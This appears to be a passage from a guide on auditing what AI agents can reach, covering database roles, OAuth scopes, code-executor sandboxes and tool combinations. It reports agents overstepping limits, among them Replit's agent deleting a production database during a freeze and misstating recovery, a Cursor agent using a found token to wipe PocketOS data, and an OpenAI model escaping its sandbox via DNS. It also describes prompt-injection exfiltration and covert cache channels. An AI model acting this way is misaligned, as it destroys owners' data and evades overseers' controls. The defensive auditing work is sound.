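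The PostgreSQL manual states that superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row-level security. A table's owner normally bypasses it too, but can opt in with `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY`. Functions that run with their owner's rights can also return data that the caller couldn't otherwise see. An auditor therefore has to check the role's attributes, the tables' ownership and these functions, as well as the row-level security policies.

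The policy must also identify the current customer. If every customer's query arrives under the same role, the server may record the customer's number in a session setting for the policy to read. This can work well with fixed queries, but a tool that accepts any SQL may allow a query that changes the setting. On a reused connection, the setting may also still contain the previous customer's number. The refund assistant would be safer with fixed queries, or with a separate identity for each customer.

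In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an MCP server for Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. In the scenario, a developer asked an assistant in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the finding that the assistant used a role called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. The planted instructions could therefore direct the assistant to read private data elsewhere in the database and write it to a field the attacker could see.

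Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, though it concedes that the server in the demonstration ran with a higher-privileged role. The database applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempt that role, so people's data could still leak.

Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to detect dangerous content, and found that these measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. Supabase also offers a read-only mode, a setting that limits the server to one project, and a choice of which tools to enable. In the demonstration, read-only mode would have prevented the attacker from getting data out through the ticket, because the assistant couldn't have written to it. The assistant could still have read the data, which could have leaked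 another way.

The read-only mode now runs queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user, so the role's permissions enforce the restriction. Supabase recommends this mode and the single-project limit, and its dashboard fills in both settings. But the settings depend on parameters in the server's address, and a sample configuration in Supabase's instructions omits those parameters. A user who copies that sample gets a server with write access to every project in the account. An auditor should check the address in the configuration file before accepting that an owner uses the recommended settings.

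### Testing with planted rows and rolled-back writes

To test a policy that limits which rows the tool can read, the auditor can add two invented customers to a copy of the database, each with one order. While acting as the first customer, the auditor requests both orders through the tool, which should return only the first customer's order. The test has to use the tool's own database role, because an administrator's account is probably exempt from the policy and would return both orders even if the policy worked for the tool.

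To test the updates, the auditor logs in to the copy directly under the tool's role, starts a transaction, changes a planted row, confirms the change and rolls it back. The auditor can test the deletion function the same way, with a planted payment. These tests show what the role permits without the server's filter. The auditor then repeats the writes through the tool. The server controls the transaction there and may commit the change, so the auditor needs a snapshot of the copy to restore afterwards.

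After each write, the auditor should inspect the database over a separate connection. When Sawicki renamed the table in ProxySQL, the tool's reply contained only the result of the harmless first statement.

If a write fails, the error message helps to identify what stopped it. PostgreSQL returns one message when a role lacks permission and another when a transaction is read-only, and a filter usually has its own. A read-only transaction error doesn't show whether the role also lacks write permission, so this has to be checked through the direct login. The audit report should record the result for each layer, because if the read-only transaction is the only protection, a single flaw in it could allow writes to the database.

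### Replit's agent and the production database

A development database can protect live data from an agent that needs to make changes, but only if it is actually separate from the live database. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted a database with 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

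Lemkin intended the agent to work on the app without touching live data, and to change nothing during the freeze. But the agent had much wider access, because Replit then used the same database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. SaaStr writes that it had never imagined this. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the deleted data, but he recovered it. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and announced the automatic separation of development and production databases.

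Replit's agent can now change the development database but can only read production, through a continuously updated copy called a replica. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes one way the agent can still change production indirectly. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's changes in table structure to production, which can include removing a column and its data. Replit flags such changes, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval, so an auditor should record this access as reachable with approval. Publishing doesn't copy functions or grants, so permissions in the development database are poor evidence of permissions in production.

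A database role can't protect data from someone who controls the underlying storage. In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software provider for car rental companies. The agent acted through the hosting company, using an API token that, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, it had found in an unrelated file. An audit of the database's roles alone would have missed the token's access.

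### The case for broad roles

Some jobs need broad access. An analyst who asks an agent why refunds rose in March can't list in advance which tables the agent will need, since the cause may be late deliveries or a new supplier. An agent that changes table structures needs powerful permissions. Datadog Security Labs acknowledges that agents often need more open-ended tools than traditional security practice would allow. Such access isn't excessive if the owner has approved it.

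Analysis jobs rarely need a broad role on the live database. Running them on a replica prevents changes to production even if the submitted SQL gets past every filter. The replica still contains salaries and names, so the owner may also want to limit the agent's role to views that leave them out. Somebody then has to maintain those views, and the agent will sometimes lack a column it needs.

Another option is to give the agent separate tools for reading and writing, but this helps only if the tools have different permissions. Supabase's server has one tool for ordinary queries, `execute_sql`, and another for structural changes, `apply_migration`. Outside read-only mode, however, `execute_sql` accepts raw SQL, and only its description directs the model to use `apply_migration` for structural changes. In read-only mode, the server disables `apply_migration` and runs `execute_sql` as a restricted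 user, so permissions enforce the restriction. An owner who wants both tools can connect the reading tool under a read-only role and limit the writing tool to a development copy. A person then moves approved changes to production.

Supabase goes further and advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data. This is sound for building and testing software, but the refund assistant can't follow it, because a customer's duplicate charge from this morning won't be in a test database. The assistant needs current data, from production or a replica, and a role that can read three tables.

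## API tokens and their scopes

A database administrator can create a role that can only read three tables. An owner who connects an agent to an online service such as Gmail or Microsoft 365 has less freedom, because the provider decides which scopes exist and what each one authorises. If no scope matches the job exactly, even a carefully chosen token will grant more access than the job needs.

### From scopes to operations

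To find out what a token can do, the auditor needs the provider's table of scopes and operations. For a scope s, let M(s) be the set of operations that s authorises. Xu defines the footprint of a grant F, which is a set of scopes, as

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F,

that is, every operation that at least one scope in the grant authorises. If a task T needs a certain set of operations, the grant is sufficient when T ⊆ A(F), and the operations in A(F) but not in T are more than the task requires.

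Google's table instead lists, for each method (a single API operation), the scopes that authorise it. A token needs only one of them, so the auditor selects every method whose list includes at least one of the token's scopes. If one scope authorises 10 methods and another authorises 8, with 5 in common, a token with both has a footprint of 13. Such overlaps are common. Xu found that 46.0% of Google's methods list more than one scope, and one method lists 73.

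Scope names are an unreliable guide to what each scope authorises. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) maps which scopes contain which others in ten applications. In Google Calendar, the general scope for reading events authorises fewer methods than the scope for reading only events on calendars the user owns. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't cover everything that `Mail.Read` does.

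The Calendar example also shows that a scope with a larger footprint may apply to less data, because a footprint counts only methods. An audit compares pairs of operations and resources, so the auditor also has to find out whose data each operation can touch.

### Delegated and application access

What a token's scope allows depends largely on whether the agent acts for a user or under its own identity. Microsoft illustrates the difference with `Files.Read.All`, a permission in Microsoft Graph, the API through which programs use Microsoft 365 data. As a delegated permission, it lets an app act for a signed-in user and read the files that user can already open. As an application permission, it lets the app read every file in the organisation with no user signed in. An auditor who records only the permission's name can't tell which access the app has.

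Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes delegated access as an intersection:

Effective access = Access granted to the app ∩ Access the user has.

Suppose an app has delegated permission to update every profile in the company. An ordinary employee still can't use it to change a colleague's profile, but an administrator can. The auditor should therefore test the app with its most privileged user as well as a typical one.

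Microsoft applies the same rule to AI agents, so an agent that schedules meetings for Alice with delegated access can manage only her calendar. This is a good defence against the confused deputy problem, because people can't use the agent to get what the service would refuse them directly. Surapani and colleagues note that the policy of the company running the agent may also prohibit something the user is allowed to do, and that authority should only shrink as one agent delegates to another.

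The rule works only if the service recognises the user. The shop's customers have no accounts with its payment provider, so a refund assistant has to call the provider under the shop's identity. The shop's server must then work out which payments each customer may see.

Delegated permissions don't limit an agent to the data its task requires. If a user can open 50,000 files and asks an agent to summarize one, delegated `Files.Read.All` lets the agent read all 50,000. Microsoft offers narrower permissions, such as access to a single team's chats, but only for some Graph features.

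The auditor also has to look beyond scopes, because an app can gain access through an administrative role or by owning a resource. Microsoft warns that some roles give access beyond Graph. For agents registered in its identity system, Microsoft blocks certain permissions, including full control of user accounts, and even an administrator can't grant them. But Microsoft still allows these agents to hold roles such as Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, so an agent with modest scopes may have extensive powers over a company's email or documents.

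### Tasks with no single smallest grant

Least privilege seems to assume that one of the grants that would let an agent do its job is smaller than all the others. Xu checked this assumption against the tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Google's table covers 23,852 methods in 517 APIs. Microsoft's table, for its Graph API, has 919 permissions and 22,305 bindings. Each binding connects an endpoint (an address where Graph carries out an operation) to the permissions that authorise it.

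Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if its footprint lies entirely inside the other's. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is smaller. Some tasks have several minimal grants, each authorising something the others don't, so no single grant is the smallest.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated access with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
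| Graph, application access | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated access with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, resource tasks | 2,822 | 3.2% |

Xu generated these tasks from the tables and did not observe agents at work. A Google resource task is all the methods for one kind of resource, and a Graph task is a group of endpoints with similar addresses. The percentages therefore describe the providers' catalogues, not how often a deployed agent runs into the problem. Google's rate hardly changed when Xu picked methods at random (3.4% to 4.0%), but Xu tried only one way of grouping Graph's endpoints. The figure for personal accounts comes from only 24 tasks.

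In one of the Google cases, an agent needs to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, a service for analysing large datasets. Either of two minimal grants allows this.

| Scope | Methods | Services | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

An owner who mainly fears damage to the data should probably choose the read-only scope. If the company keeps confidential material in other Google services, `bigquery` may be safer, because it reaches fewer of them. Oddly, Xu counts 61 methods that change something under the read-only scope. Some may be harmless, because Xu infers changes from the type of web request and excludes known exceptions. An auditor should look up those methods before relying on the scope's name or the count.

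Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the rating often doesn't help an owner choose between permissions that would both work. For example, an application that has to list and create permission grants, the records that give apps delegated access, can use either `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 355 endpoints, or `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All`, which reaches 11. Microsoft rates both at 4, which is defensible because either one lets an application hand out further access. But an owner who saw only the ratings would have no reason to prefer the permission that reaches 11 endpoints.

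The rating is coarse in general. In the two main Graph modes, it gives both grants the same score in 67.4% and 74.4% of pairs of competing minimal grants, but it also does so in about 61% of pairs where one grant is clearly smaller.

More detailed measures don't always show which grant is broader. Xu compared grants by the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether they include administrative operations. Two of these measures rank the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the competing Google pairs, 23.4% of Graph's delegated work pairs, and 15.7% of its application pairs.

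### How models choose between grants

Xu also had six frontier models choose grants for 285 Graph tasks. The models were told to pick the grant that added the least authority from a list that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. Over 1,708 decisions, they picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time and a grant that was smallest on all four measures 66.7% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as small as the chosen one on every measure and smaller on at least one.

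A minimal grant can still compare badly with another minimal grant on every measure. For example, two minimal grants for editing a message in Microsoft Teams allow 6 and 265 operations. The larger grant is minimal only because it lacks something that the smaller one includes. A model would get full marks for either grant on a benchmark that checks only for minimality.

The highest achievable figure may be below 100%, rather than 66.7% being a score out of 100, because some lists may have had no grant that was smallest on all four measures. The 22.1% is more worrying, since a better option by these measures was always available. But the measures count operations without weighting them by risk, and six dangerous operations could be worse than 265 trivial ones.

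In a separate test that offered only minimal grants, models chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw just the names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant authorised. An owner choosing between scopes would probably benefit from seeing the operation counts too.

### Computing a minimal set with MiniScope

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, always returns one answer. The agent submits a plan of API calls, and a solver chooses scopes so as to

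minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v,

where x_v is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The selected scopes must between them authorise every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorises. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any new scopes, keeps the real credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved set. This added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

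For the BigQuery task, the solver would choose `bigquery`, because 286 is less than 565. If the cost were the number of methods that change something, it would choose `cloud-platform.read-only`, because 61 is less than 144. Both calculations are correct, but whoever defines the cost is making a decision that belongs to the owner. Zhu and colleagues let developers adapt the definition.

Adding up the scopes' method counts can also lead the solver to select a larger footprint. Suppose two scopes authorise 10 methods each and share 8 of them. Their counts add up to 20, although their combined footprint is only 12 methods. If a single scope with 15 methods would also do the job, the solver selects it.

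MiniScope is still a good way to find permissions that tools don't need. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with those their tools needed, and found six set-ups that requested too many. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 methods when its tools needed 32. The extra access allowed it to modify and delete email, although the interface offered only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that allowed it to change and delete files. The providers may have changed these connectors since the study appeared in December 2025.

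The solver also did better than language models that had to work out the scopes from the services' documentation. The best models of 2025 matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time. That is well below the 99.0% in Xu's test, but Xu's models were newer and only had to choose from a list.

### Reporting the alternatives

Microsoft's *Reducing overprivileged permissions and apps* calls an app overprivileged if it has an unused permission, which none of its calls need, or a reducible one, which a lower-privileged permission could replace. These labels are useful for most findings, and the owner can usually fix both kinds without much debate.

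In the BigQuery case, the agent needs one of two scopes, and neither is a smaller version of the other. Whichever scope the owner chooses will authorise hundreds of methods that the agent doesn't need, so even a minimal token can have a great deal of excess access.

Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An audit report would then list each minimal grant with its counts and the worst action it would allow, such as deleting datasets or reading another department's files. The owner chooses one, and the register records the choice and the reason.

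If neither grant is acceptable, the owner can put the token behind a server that exposes only a few operations, like the refund tool with its three fixed queries. Only the provider can narrow the token itself, by adding a scope that covers just what the two grants have in common.

Requesting scopes one at a time, as the work requires them, still involves choosing which scope to request, but it seldom leads to a broader final grant than necessary. Xu simulated 23,448 multi-step jobs on Google's APIs, taking the narrowest grant at each step. In at least 98.8% of them, the final grant was also minimal for the whole job.

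### Surveys of tokens in use

Providers' tables list the permissions owners could grant, without showing which ones they do grant. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied which permissions third-party Microsoft 365 apps request. They found more than 8,000 apps but could get both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these into 24 topics by description and used three statistical methods to look for apps whose permissions differed from those of similar apps. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13% of those analyzed.

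The share of apps flagged doesn't measure how many had excess access, because the methods also flagged apps with unusually few permissions and apps that used Microsoft's narrow single-team permissions, which few other apps use. Longo and colleagues examined eight flagged apps by hand and report that six had permissions that were excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions of the individual apps support this for only four. One of the four was Vacation Tracker, which helps employees manage their time off. It had application access to calendars and could change any employee's events.

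Comparing an app with similar apps also misses excess access that the whole group shares. Two notification apps could read Teams conversations for no obvious reason, but the methods didn't flag them because many other notification apps requested the same access. Checking against a signed register avoids this problem because each app's access is compared with what its own job requires.

The best-known survey of MCP servers, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), comes from Astrix, a company that sells credential security. It reports that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% use static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. A language model extracted these figures from the servers' README files and couldn't identify the type of credential for another 26.4%. The headline figure of 5,200 servers is too high. Skverer found that about 30% of the repositories didn't contain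 a real server, so the percentages probably describe about 3,600 servers.

Many developers may have had no alternative to static keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some services don't support OAuth. A static key is a problem mainly because it keeps working long after someone copies it. It can have much narrower permissions than an OAuth token. The survey didn't examine permissions, so it can't show how many servers have more access than they need.

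### The PocketOS token

A Cursor agent's deletion of PocketOS's production data in April 2026 shows what a broad token can do. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It found a Railway token elsewhere in the company's files. PocketOS's chief executive, Jer Crane, said the company had created that token only to add and remove custom domains.

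In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the token had too much access. It was intended for only two operations on domains, but Abdelwahab writes that it was an account-scoped token, the broadest kind, which covers everything in every workspace the account belongs to. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its interface didn't make clear which to choose.

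The deletion took effect at once because the token was used to call Railway's API directly. The same deletion in Railway's dashboard could have been undone within 48 hours. Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports, and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The backups had only appeared to be lost, and Railway now delays their deletion too.

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes Railway's workspace and project tokens by the part of the account they cover, not by the operations they allow. A token for the production project might still have been able to delete that project's volume, even if PocketOS needed it only for domains. A token restricted to staging would have protected production but couldn't have managed the live domains. Only Railway's OAuth option, designed for third-party apps, has what Abdelwahab calls granular permissions.

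This token would not have appeared in an inventory of the agent's configured tools, because nobody had given it to the agent. The auditor also has to search the files an agent can read for credentials, and work out what each one gives access to.

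## Code executors

A code executor runs programs that the model writes. Agents use executors to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts and test software. If a program can read a file containing a credential, such as PocketOS's Railway token, it can also use that credential in the same run.

Auditors can list the operations of a file tool, a database role or an online service, but a code executor's main argument is a program, which can attempt anything its programming language can express. What the executor can reach therefore depends almost entirely on its environment, not on the tool's functions.

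Narrowing the environment is safer than filtering the code, because filtering requires predicting what a program will do. Developers have repeatedly failed at this with SQL, which is a much smaller language. The auditor should measure how narrow the environment is.

Suppose the shop adds an executor so that support staff can upload a spreadsheet of refunds and ask for a chart. The owner's register allows the code to read that spreadsheet and write the chart. It rules out network connections, cloud resources and anything that remains after the session ends.

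### The five parts of the environment

| Part | What the audit asks | A harmless check |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted files | Which files can the code read or change besides those the job supplies? | List the mounted folders, then try to read a planted marker in a folder that should be out of reach |
| Environment variables and secrets | Does the code inherit passwords or keys from the program that started it? | Give the parent program a fake secret and look for it from inside; print the names of other variables, never their values |
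| Outbound network, including name lookups | Can the code send anything outside? | Try to connect to a test server the company owns, look up a unique name in a domain it owns, and read the logs of both |
| Cloud identity | Which identity does the code act under, and what may that identity do? | Request the identity's name, read its permissions from the live account, and try to read a planted marker in storage the job doesn't need |
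| State shared between sessions | Can one session leave something that another can read? | Leave a marker in one session, end it, and look for the marker in a new session under a second test user |

Code executors are easier to test than most tools in one respect, because the auditor can submit a program that runs all these checks from inside the executor. As with other tools, the auditor should submit the program directly instead of asking the model to run it.

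Name lookups need a separate check, because an environment that blocks connections but forwards lookups still has a narrow channel to the outside. Before a program connects to a website, it sends the site's name to a domain name system (DNS) server, which returns a numerical address. If that server doesn't know the address, it passes the query on until the query reaches a server that answers for the domain. Whoever runs that last server receives the name and chooses the reply, so both can carry data.

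This channel can be open even when the executor returns an error. When researchers at the security company BeyondTrust tried an ordinary web request from Amazon's executor, the request appeared to fail, but their own outside server had recorded the lookup. The check therefore uses a domain the company owns and reads the log there.

The identity check can mislead in a similar way. According to Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role*, all code in such an executor acts under the role its creator attached when setting it up. In one mode of Amazon's executor, the code can connect to Amazon's storage service but not to the service that returns the identity's name, so a request for the name fails. An auditor who stopped there might conclude that the executor had no identity, but the configuration will show which role it has.

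### AgentCore's Sandbox mode

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS service for running agents. Its executor, Code Interpreter, runs code in a lightweight virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. Owners choose how much network access the code gets. AWS originally described one option, Sandbox mode, as an isolated environment "with no external access".

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS lookups of outside names still left the sandbox. The researchers showed that someone who could influence the submitted code could use these lookups to send it commands and receive data, including any stored file the executor's role could read. An attacker would first have to get code running inside the sandbox, but could do so through prompt injection or a compromised package among the more than 270 that came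 with the executor.

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, but by 17 November it had told the researchers it had rolled the fix back. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the path on 15 April. Some accounts are now out of date, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* and the FAQ at the end of BeyondTrust's post.

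In a later independent test on 26 April, Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) ran the same harmless program in each network mode in AWS's Frankfurt region. VPC mode connects the executor to a virtual private cloud, the customer's private network inside AWS.

| Network mode | Lookups of outside names | Connections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Succeeded | Every outside address tested |
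| Sandbox | Failed | Only Amazon S3, the AWS file storage service |
| VPC without DNS filtering | Succeeded | Only an AWS service for which Gebala had set up a private connection |
| VPC with DNS filtering | Failed | The same AWS service |

The result for Sandbox mode agrees with BeyondTrust's update. It would be weak evidence on its own, because Gebala looked only from inside one region, and a DNS server can forward a query without returning the answer. He also suggests that earlier reports of the leak may have described Public mode, but that is unlikely because AWS's public statement on the finding confirmed that Sandbox mode resolved names.

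AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gebala tested it with a private network that had no route to the internet, but surprisingly, AWS's default DNS server still resolved outside names. Adding a filter that allowed only AWS names stopped this. Gebala showed that the path was open, but he didn't run an outside name server to confirm that data could leave through it. Customers can control lookups in VPC mode, as AWS's statement had promised, but they have to configure this themselves.

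The path that BeyondTrust found in Sandbox mode is therefore probably closed, but an unfiltered VPC may have a similar one. Sandbox mode also isn't fully isolated, and AWS no longer says it is. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as having "limited external network access" and lists S3 as reachable. Gebala points out that data could leave through S3 if the executor's role is allowed to write to a bucket (a storage container) that an attacker controls. He didn't test this, but restricting the role would prevent it, while the mode's network limits would not.

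AWS's own compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, shouldn't replace a test. It marks executors in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant. An executor in a VPC without DNS filtering would pass, although Gebala found that outside DNS lookups worked there and were blocked in Sandbox mode. The check also covers only executors that customers create. AWS supplies a built-in executor too, which Gebala found in the web console but not in the list that AWS's API returns, so an inventory made through the API would miss it.

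An executor's name doesn't reliably show its network access either. One code sample in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* creates an executor called `myTestSandbox1` and sets its network mode to Public.

### The AgentCore starter roles

Amazon's executor can do more damage if it has a powerful role. AWS offered a starter toolkit, a command-line program that set up an agent and created its roles automatically. BeyondTrust found that the toolkit's default role could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account. The role also had full access to DynamoDB, a database service, and to every password and key in AWS's secrets store. The shop's chart program needs none of this access, but some published examples used the role for code executors.

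Owners can also give an executor a broad role by mistake, because several AgentCore components accept the same roles. A gateway that connects an agent to other services may need to fetch passwords. If the owner reuses the gateway's role for the executor, any submitted program can fetch those passwords too.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, examined the roles that the toolkit created for agents. An agent with one of these roles could read and alter the memories of every other agent in the account, download every container image (the packaged software from which the agents run), and run code in every executor. Because each executor has its own role, an agent with limited permissions could act through an executor with greater ones, another instance of the confused deputy problem.

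AWS told Unit 42 that these roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, from the security vendor Mitigant, reports that users should now move to a newer command-line program. The warning doesn't change roles that customers have already created, so an auditor should look for them in any account where somebody has used the toolkit.

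AWS's current guidance, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, is narrower. It restricts broad deployment permissions to development and testing. Its sample role for an agent that runs from a container image has no permissions on stored files, secrets, code executors or other agents' memories. But the role can still download images from every repository in the account's region, and the agent presumably needs only its own repository. An owner who copies the sample should replace the wildcard that allows this with the name of that repository.

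### Vertex AI Agent Engine's default identity

Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine runs agents that customers build and deploy. Customers supply the code for an agent's tools, and by default that code ran under the identity of a service agent, an account that Google manages so that its services can work with a customer's resources.

Unlike AWS, Google hadn't promised isolation. It implicitly offered customers a way to deploy an agent for a particular job. A currency-conversion agent, for example, needs an exchange rate but no stored files. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the default identity could list and read everything in the project's Cloud Storage, and that code inside the agent could obtain the identity's credentials. A project may contain data from many unrelated applications, so a fault in the currency agent could expose all of it.

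Working for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) had already examined the same identity in *Double Agent*. They found that it could also read all chat sessions and the stored memories of agents in the project. A check for files left on the machine would miss this shared state because the conversations are stored in a separate service. To test for it, the auditor should plant a marker in one test conversation and try to read it from another agent.

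Unit 42 also found that the identity's token had scopes for Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers couldn't edit these scopes. The scopes alone didn't give access to anyone's mailbox, because the identity also needed permissions that Google doesn't grant by default. An auditor should therefore not report the mailboxes as reachable, but should still note the scopes, since one later grant could make them usable.

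Google responded by documenting which accounts and resources the service uses, and advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account. It has also changed the deployment process since Unit 42's test. The product is now called Agent Runtime, and Google Cloud offers each agent its own identity, which isn't shared by default. Customers can also limit the resources each agent can use, whatever its other permissions. It is unclear from the description of this option whether the older default identity still has access to storage. An auditor should check which identity each deployed agent has and list its permissions from the live project.

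Customers who choose their own identity can still grant it too broad a role. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that ready-made roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs, and recommends custom ones.

### Whose intention sets the baseline

AWS initially acknowledged the problem but later said its services were "operating as expected". Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the behaviour was "working as intended" but passed their report to its product team. Taken at face value, these answers imply that there was no excess access.

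The platforms can reasonably argue that they supply the controls and customers are responsible for setting them. A provider builds one service for many customers and can't know what each agent is for. BeyondTrust acknowledges that S3 access in sandbox mode was a key customer requirement, and a program has to look up S3's address before connecting to it. AWS also offered a stricter mode to anyone who needed one. Broad starter roles let a beginner get an agent running with a single command, whereas a narrow role might cause a permission error that the beginner couldn't interpret.

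But customers rely on the provider's description to choose sensibly. Someone who selected Sandbox mode when AWS described it as having no external access had good reason to believe that it blocked lookups too. AWS changed the description after the report, which informs later customers but doesn't change what earlier ones meant to choose. The customer also bears most of the loss if data leaks.

AWS's own actions further weaken its answer. It deployed a fix before deciding that none was needed, and it rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. In Gebala's test after the April fix, Sandbox mode connected to S3 even though lookups of outside names failed. So even if AWS just came to prefer a stricter design, S3's need for lookups of AWS names never justified forwarding all other lookups.

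A scope audit should use the customer's intention as its baseline, because it concerns one deployment and its job. The shop's register rules out network connections for the chart program, so an outside lookup is excess access even if AWS meant to allow it. If another customer knowingly accepted such lookups, the same behaviour would not be a finding.

Choosing a mode labelled as isolated is an explicit setting, and strong evidence that the owner wanted no channel to the outside, whatever the technical means. This holds even for the many customers who had never heard of name lookups and so had no intention about them. The auditor should keep a dated copy of the description the owner relied on, since the provider may rewrite it. Where the evidence is weaker, as with Google's default identity, the auditor can ask the owner whether the currency agent was meant to read the company's files.

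Who fixes the problem depends on whether the provider considers the behaviour a defect. The customer can expect a patch if it does, but otherwise has to change the mode, replace the role or stop using the executor. An audit report should record the provider's position under the remedy and not use it to dismiss the finding.

### OpenAI's continuous containment tests

OpenAI had a similar gap in its own systems. It had given the models it trains as agents to write and run code a stored copy of the web to search instead of the live internet. On 20 September 2026, a research model was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. The model found that the environment's DNS server forwarded queries outside, and used this to question a public chatbot. In its incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*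 (2026), OpenAI concedes that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and a person cancelled the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then limited lookups to approved domains and record types, and added blocks at two independent layers.

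OpenAI also paused frontier training and had teams of its most cyber-capable models look for other ways out, using isolated copies of the infrastructure and access to code and configuration details. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines. They also found that agents on supposedly separate tasks could communicate through a processor's cache, where few customers would think to look for shared state, by changing data and timing how long it took to load.

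OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and made the tests permanent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is repeated reach testing, and using the strongest models makes sense because a barrier that stopped last year's model may not stop its successor. The tests don't rule out a route that is hard to exploit unnoticed, and Diario TI reports that outside evaluators hadn't verified every fix. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that these research settings differ from the ones where customers use its released models, so the tests are not evidence about a customer's executor.

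A company with an ordinary executor can, much more simply, run the five checks on a schedule and after every change to the environment. One test isn't enough because access can change without any customer changing a setting. In the AgentCore case, AWS deployed a fix, withdrew it within about two weeks and closed the path again five months later. The scheduled test should also run in a separate test environment that allows outside lookups and contains only invented data. If the lookup from there doesn't appear in the company's log, the test is broken, and a missing lookup from the real executor isn't evidence that the executor blocks lookups.

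## Access created by combining tools and by the passage of time

An auditor can test every tool separately, find no excess access, and still miss a way for private data to leak. An agent keeps the result of one call in its context and can use it in the next, so data can pass between two tools that aren't directly connected. Access can also grow after the audit.

### A path through three approved tools

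Suppose the shop gives its support staff a second assistant, which answers support tickets by email. Its `read_ticket` tool fetches a ticket, `find_order` looks up any customer's order, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. The owner intended each tool to have exactly this access, so no individual tool has excess access.

The auditor can draw the tools as a graph, with arrows for the directions in which data can move.

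```
support ticket  --> read_ticket --+
                                  +--> model --> send_email --> any address
customer orders --> find_order  --+
```

The auditor looks for leaks by starting at the private data and following the arrows. Customer orders can travel through `find_order`, the model and `send_email` to any address. A stranger's text can also reach the model through a ticket, so a prompt injection there could get the agent to email other people's orders to the stranger. Errico and colleagues describe this structure as a source of instructions, a source of data and a channel out. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the combination the "lethal trifecta".

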